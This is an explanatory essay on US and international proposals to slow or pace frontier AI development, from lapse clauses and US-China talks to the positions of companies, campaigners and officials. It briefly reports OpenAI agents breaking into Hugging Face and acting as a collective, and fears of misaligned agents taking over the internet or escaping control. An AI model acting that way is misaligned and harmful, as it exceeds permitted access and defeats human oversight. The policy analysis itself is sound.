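Legislators could write reciprocity into the law by having a cap on pace lapse when foreign rivals get too close. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese companies, and a cap halves American companies' speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month. If the cap lapses when the lead reaches four months, it lasts eight months, during which American companies make four months' worth of progress. If Chinese companies also slow down because they have less to copy, the cap lasts longer.

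The AI Futures Project's ceiling on estimated risk would similarly tighten or relax with China's conduct. Because officials could adjust it gradually, it is less likely to cause a sudden jump from an overhang than a cap that simply ends.

A cap that depends on what rivals are doing needs a rule for when officials don't know. Anthropic's promise to wait while it is ahead applies only if it has clear evidence of a lead, so the promise doesn't bind the company when the evidence is unclear. Congress could instead keep the cap until officials had clear evidence that a rival was about to catch up. But companies can keep their best models secret, so that cap might end too late, and a cap that required proof of restraint abroad might never take effect. American companies would also have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress to get the cap lifted.

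The cap would probably lapse near the end of takeoff, when a close race is most dangerous. Congress could limit the harm by keeping testing and security requirements in force after the cap ended. A lapse clause might still encourage restraint, because Beijing would know that the United States would hold back only while China did. This works only if each side can verify that the other is holding back.

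### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An international agreement could gain far more time than one country could alone. The AI Futures Project estimates the gain at years and potentially decades. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree on limits before either passes serious domestic regulation. The group now thinks starting with domestic regulation may be more realistic.

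Under the plan, companies would publish all their AI research, which would also make violations easier to detect. Engineers would modify data centers so that the facilities could serve customers but not train models. The two governments would then have time to develop ceilings on estimated risk, which are hard to implement quickly. The group thinks that without this preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because neither could be sure how the other was using its chips. The two sides would also have to agree on auditors and find any chips outside the agreement.

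Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in binding limits in the past. According to Abiri, American officials argued that authoritarian competitors would ignore a pause, while Beijing warned against any framework that might hold back China's progress. Anthropic, in a post on American AI leadership in 2028, argues that defending the American lead in computing power would make cooperation with China on safety more likely. Chinese officials may disagree, since their ambassador to the UN accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony" by obstructing others.

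Talks between the United States and China advanced in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included that commitment.

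None of these commitments restricts how fast either country develops AI. They are close to what Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, recommends in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Amir argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, but that some restraints benefit whoever adopts them. An army that lets its weapons escalate without permission endangers itself first, and both sides want to avoid a war that neither chose. Amir proposes human control over lethal force and crisis hotlines between the two countries. He hopes that keeping these promises will build trust that could support deeper cooperation.

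## What do the main parties to the debate want?

The American and Chinese governments have not agreed to slow AI development, and Americans disagree about whether anyone should. They differ mainly over whether careful engineering can keep advanced AI under control, and over how much a company or country loses by developing it second.

### Those who want a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the strictest rule, the treaty its researchers drafted to make large training runs illegal. It fears that superintelligence would escape human control despite ordinary precautions. Nate Soares, who works there, attacked "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, for softening the danger by saying only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares argues that experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above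 90, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, reproduces the criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and thinks it is too harsh but points in the right direction.

The institute wants a treaty because no country can stop AI development everywhere on its own. The campaign group PauseAI also wants an international agreement, which would stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2023, Control AI asked for a global compute cap.

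In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute gathered a broader group behind its Statement on Superintelligence, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. It doesn't explain how officials would recognize a model that is one step away from superintelligence. A law based on it alone would have the same weakness as Senator Sanders's proposed ban, because companies could race until the last step.

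These groups assume that nobody will learn to control superintelligence in the next few years, and that governments could enforce a halt until someone does. If the first assumption is wrong, a long halt would postpone medical advances for little benefit. If the second is wrong, less careful developers might continue the work in secret.

### Those who want the tools ready first

The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, while competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

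Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Mowshowitz quotes a count, from the day the letter appeared, of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. That was about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their employees, based on staff numbers on LinkedIn. Few ordinary employees signed, but many senior researchers did, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

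The signers disagreed about what should happen next. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. A colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any stop. Their signatures therefore show support for preparing a limit on pace, but not necessarily for imposing one.

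The plan works only if the tools are ready in time. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, noted that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. Chips secure enough for remote monitoring may take longer than that. Governments could train inspectors and require reports on computing power sooner, but they would still have to decide when to use them, and the signers didn't propose a trigger.

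### Dario Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei signed the July letter and went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

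Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model depends on the same assumption.

The September plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would coordinate limits on progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the United States would hold Chinese developers back with chip export controls and measures against distillation, while also offering China a deal that included model testing and a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Beijing would have to agree to a shared limit with a government that was also trying to keep it behind.

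In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a US law. The table uses the summary in blogger Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Required process |
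| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine models and can block release or internal training | Safety floor with the power to halt work |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside companies with the access employees have | Outside audit |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Limit on pace |
| Pacing the frontier | Companies may not train or deploy models past set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Conditional halt |

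Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier and to leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

#### How much time a waiting period gains

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment it may extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

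The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a full stop to AI development. In response to the September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After the 14-day offer, he changed Amodei's proposed speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026).

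Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because during each wait a company can plan experiments, prepare data and keep using its previous model for research.

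On Gan's full-speed path, a 90-day wait at the end of takeoff would limit a company's research to models about halfway in capability. A 14-day wait would allow models more than three quarters of the way. Both waits are much milder than the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule.

Anthropic has also taken steps that cause longer delays. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

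#### Why not stop?

Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and careful companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that even careful companies couldn't build AI safely. The institute's position is based on that belief, so better inspections or a longer waiting period wouldn't settle the disagreement.

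Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. The belief also justifies Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy, in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that if even the best company's practices are inadequate, persuading others to match them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

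### Those who want standards without a limit

Google published its white paper on AI governance in June 2026. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, proposed an industry-backed organization, overseen by the federal government, that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary audits. Governments would adapt existing laws for ordinary uses. Walker (2026) presents this as a way to keep people safe "without impacting progress", and treats overregulation as a danger comparable to having no rules.

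Google's proposal is weaker than a safety floor because the audits would be voluntary. It also assumes that safety and speed won't conflict. A standard that must not affect progress can't require a company to wait when its tests are inconclusive, which is when Amodei and the July signers think waiting would matter most. In September, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. But Constantin reports that in late November, a day before Amodei's second essay, the company attributed the leap in its Gemini model to self-improvement.

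OpenAI's June blueprint would bind companies more tightly. Under it, Congress would turn the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from regulating the same risks. Companies would evaluate severe risks, publish frameworks and hire auditors each year. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model. For example, if Congress allowed 30 days and an evaluation took 45, the requirement would delay the release by a month without producing a result in time.

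*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading for the Institute for Security + Technology, finds a further problem of timing. Congress could override state laws immediately, but CAISI would need years to develop ways to measure self-improvement and loss of control. Meanwhile, companies might face neither the state laws nor working new rules. Anthropic's proposal eight days later would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

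OpenAI's main concern in the blueprint was catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up its own development. It wrote that elected governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI, but it didn't propose a limit for them to adopt.

#### Has OpenAI moved?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that by September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, Altman promised days later that the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

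A bigger change came on November 22, when Jakub Pachocki proposed shared ceilings based partly on perplexity. In the essay, he warned that AI might begin accelerating its own development as early as 2027. Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. But Pachocki set neither an initial ceiling nor a starting date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg.

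Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing, and the first test would measure how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass.

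OpenAI has moved from standards alone toward a conditional halt, but it proposes its ceiling as an agreement among developers, while Amodei has asked Congress to legislate a limit on pace. OpenAI's ceiling has no number, so nobody can tell whether it would slow anyone down. Every company could easily accept a ceiling well above today's models.

### The Trump administration's objection

Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 support that claim.

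The administration most fears losing to China. Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States paused, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Both arguments hold only if a temporary lead brings a lasting advantage and AI that people don't fully control still serves the country that builds it.

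House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium for the same reason but would let companies slow down if they want to. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But unless antitrust law lets companies agree on a pace, each would have to slow down alone, which achieves little in Gan's model.

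Republicans are divided. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and suggested that the industry design its own rules, some of which Congress could then make law.

### Is there a race to win?

The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson accept that the United States benefits from leading in AI but reject the idea of a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), they argue that competition in AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, which ended the space race, and that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival.

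They also argue that racing helps competitors, because AI knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. The release alone showed that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. For decades, a few countries have kept their lead in other technologies, such as stealth aircraft and advanced chip-printing machines, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to acquire.

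AI that improves itself could be an exception, since a small lead might grow rapidly. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader. They wrote in May, before METR's autumn study of Anthropic made the exception more plausible. Even so, a rival could still copy the results.

These scholars' argument removes a reason for refusing regulation, and they list "measured pacing of frontier development" among the policies it would make possible. If they are right that customers switch easily and no lead lasts, the prize for arriving first is smaller than developers think. In Gan's model, a smaller prize would slow the race. But companies act on the prize they expect, so they will keep racing until they share the scholars' doubts.

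### Open models

Some developers release *open models*, which anyone can download and run. Days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, nearly every major technology company signed a separate letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signers worried that restrictions would interrupt a long tradition of building on existing technology.

Anthropic did not sign. According to Willison (2026), it replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. It also warned that criminals could use powerful models in cyberattacks or biological attacks.

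Some safety floors are hard to apply to open models because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so any required test has to come before release. A cap on the research share does not restrict release, so supporters of open models could accept it more easily than a license. A rule requiring publication of research would even suit them.

### Positions that suit a business

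Each company's proposal fits its commercial interests to some degree. Google would keep audits voluntary. OpenAI would replace state laws with one federal law. Khan calls OpenAI's definition of safety, which covers only catastrophic risks, defensible and also "convenient" because it shifts much of the burden to government. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a compute cap would restrict, dissented when other technology executives endorsed a slower pace in September.

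Critics have been hardest on Anthropic. Ojha considers Amodei sincere, but writes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that "regulate us" is often "the mating call of the scaled incumbent". On November 18, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that they included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

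Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. In Gan's model, every developer gains from a common limit, so a selfish company that believed the model would lobby for one. The details of a proposal matter more than whether its sponsor benefits. A rule that keeps companies in their current order favors the leader, and one that only large companies can afford favors all the incumbents. Amodei's waiting period would let a company with a three-month lead keep it, but the five principles also include outside testers who could stop Anthropic's own training runs.

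### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that they prefer safety to speed in AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked them which the government should prioritize. Eighty percent wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing the rules. Because the question presented a slower pace as a side effect of safety rules, the answers support a safety floor that slows development somewhat, but not necessarily a law that limits the pace directly.

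The Future of Life Institute came closer to asking about a halt when it surveyed 2,000 American adults later that year. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban, and "until it is proven safe" is easy to accept when the question mentions no downside to waiting.

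Both surveys came before the events of 2026, which may have increased support for slowing down. But support might fall if pollsters asked people to accept the consequence Johnson warns about, a Chinese lead in AI.
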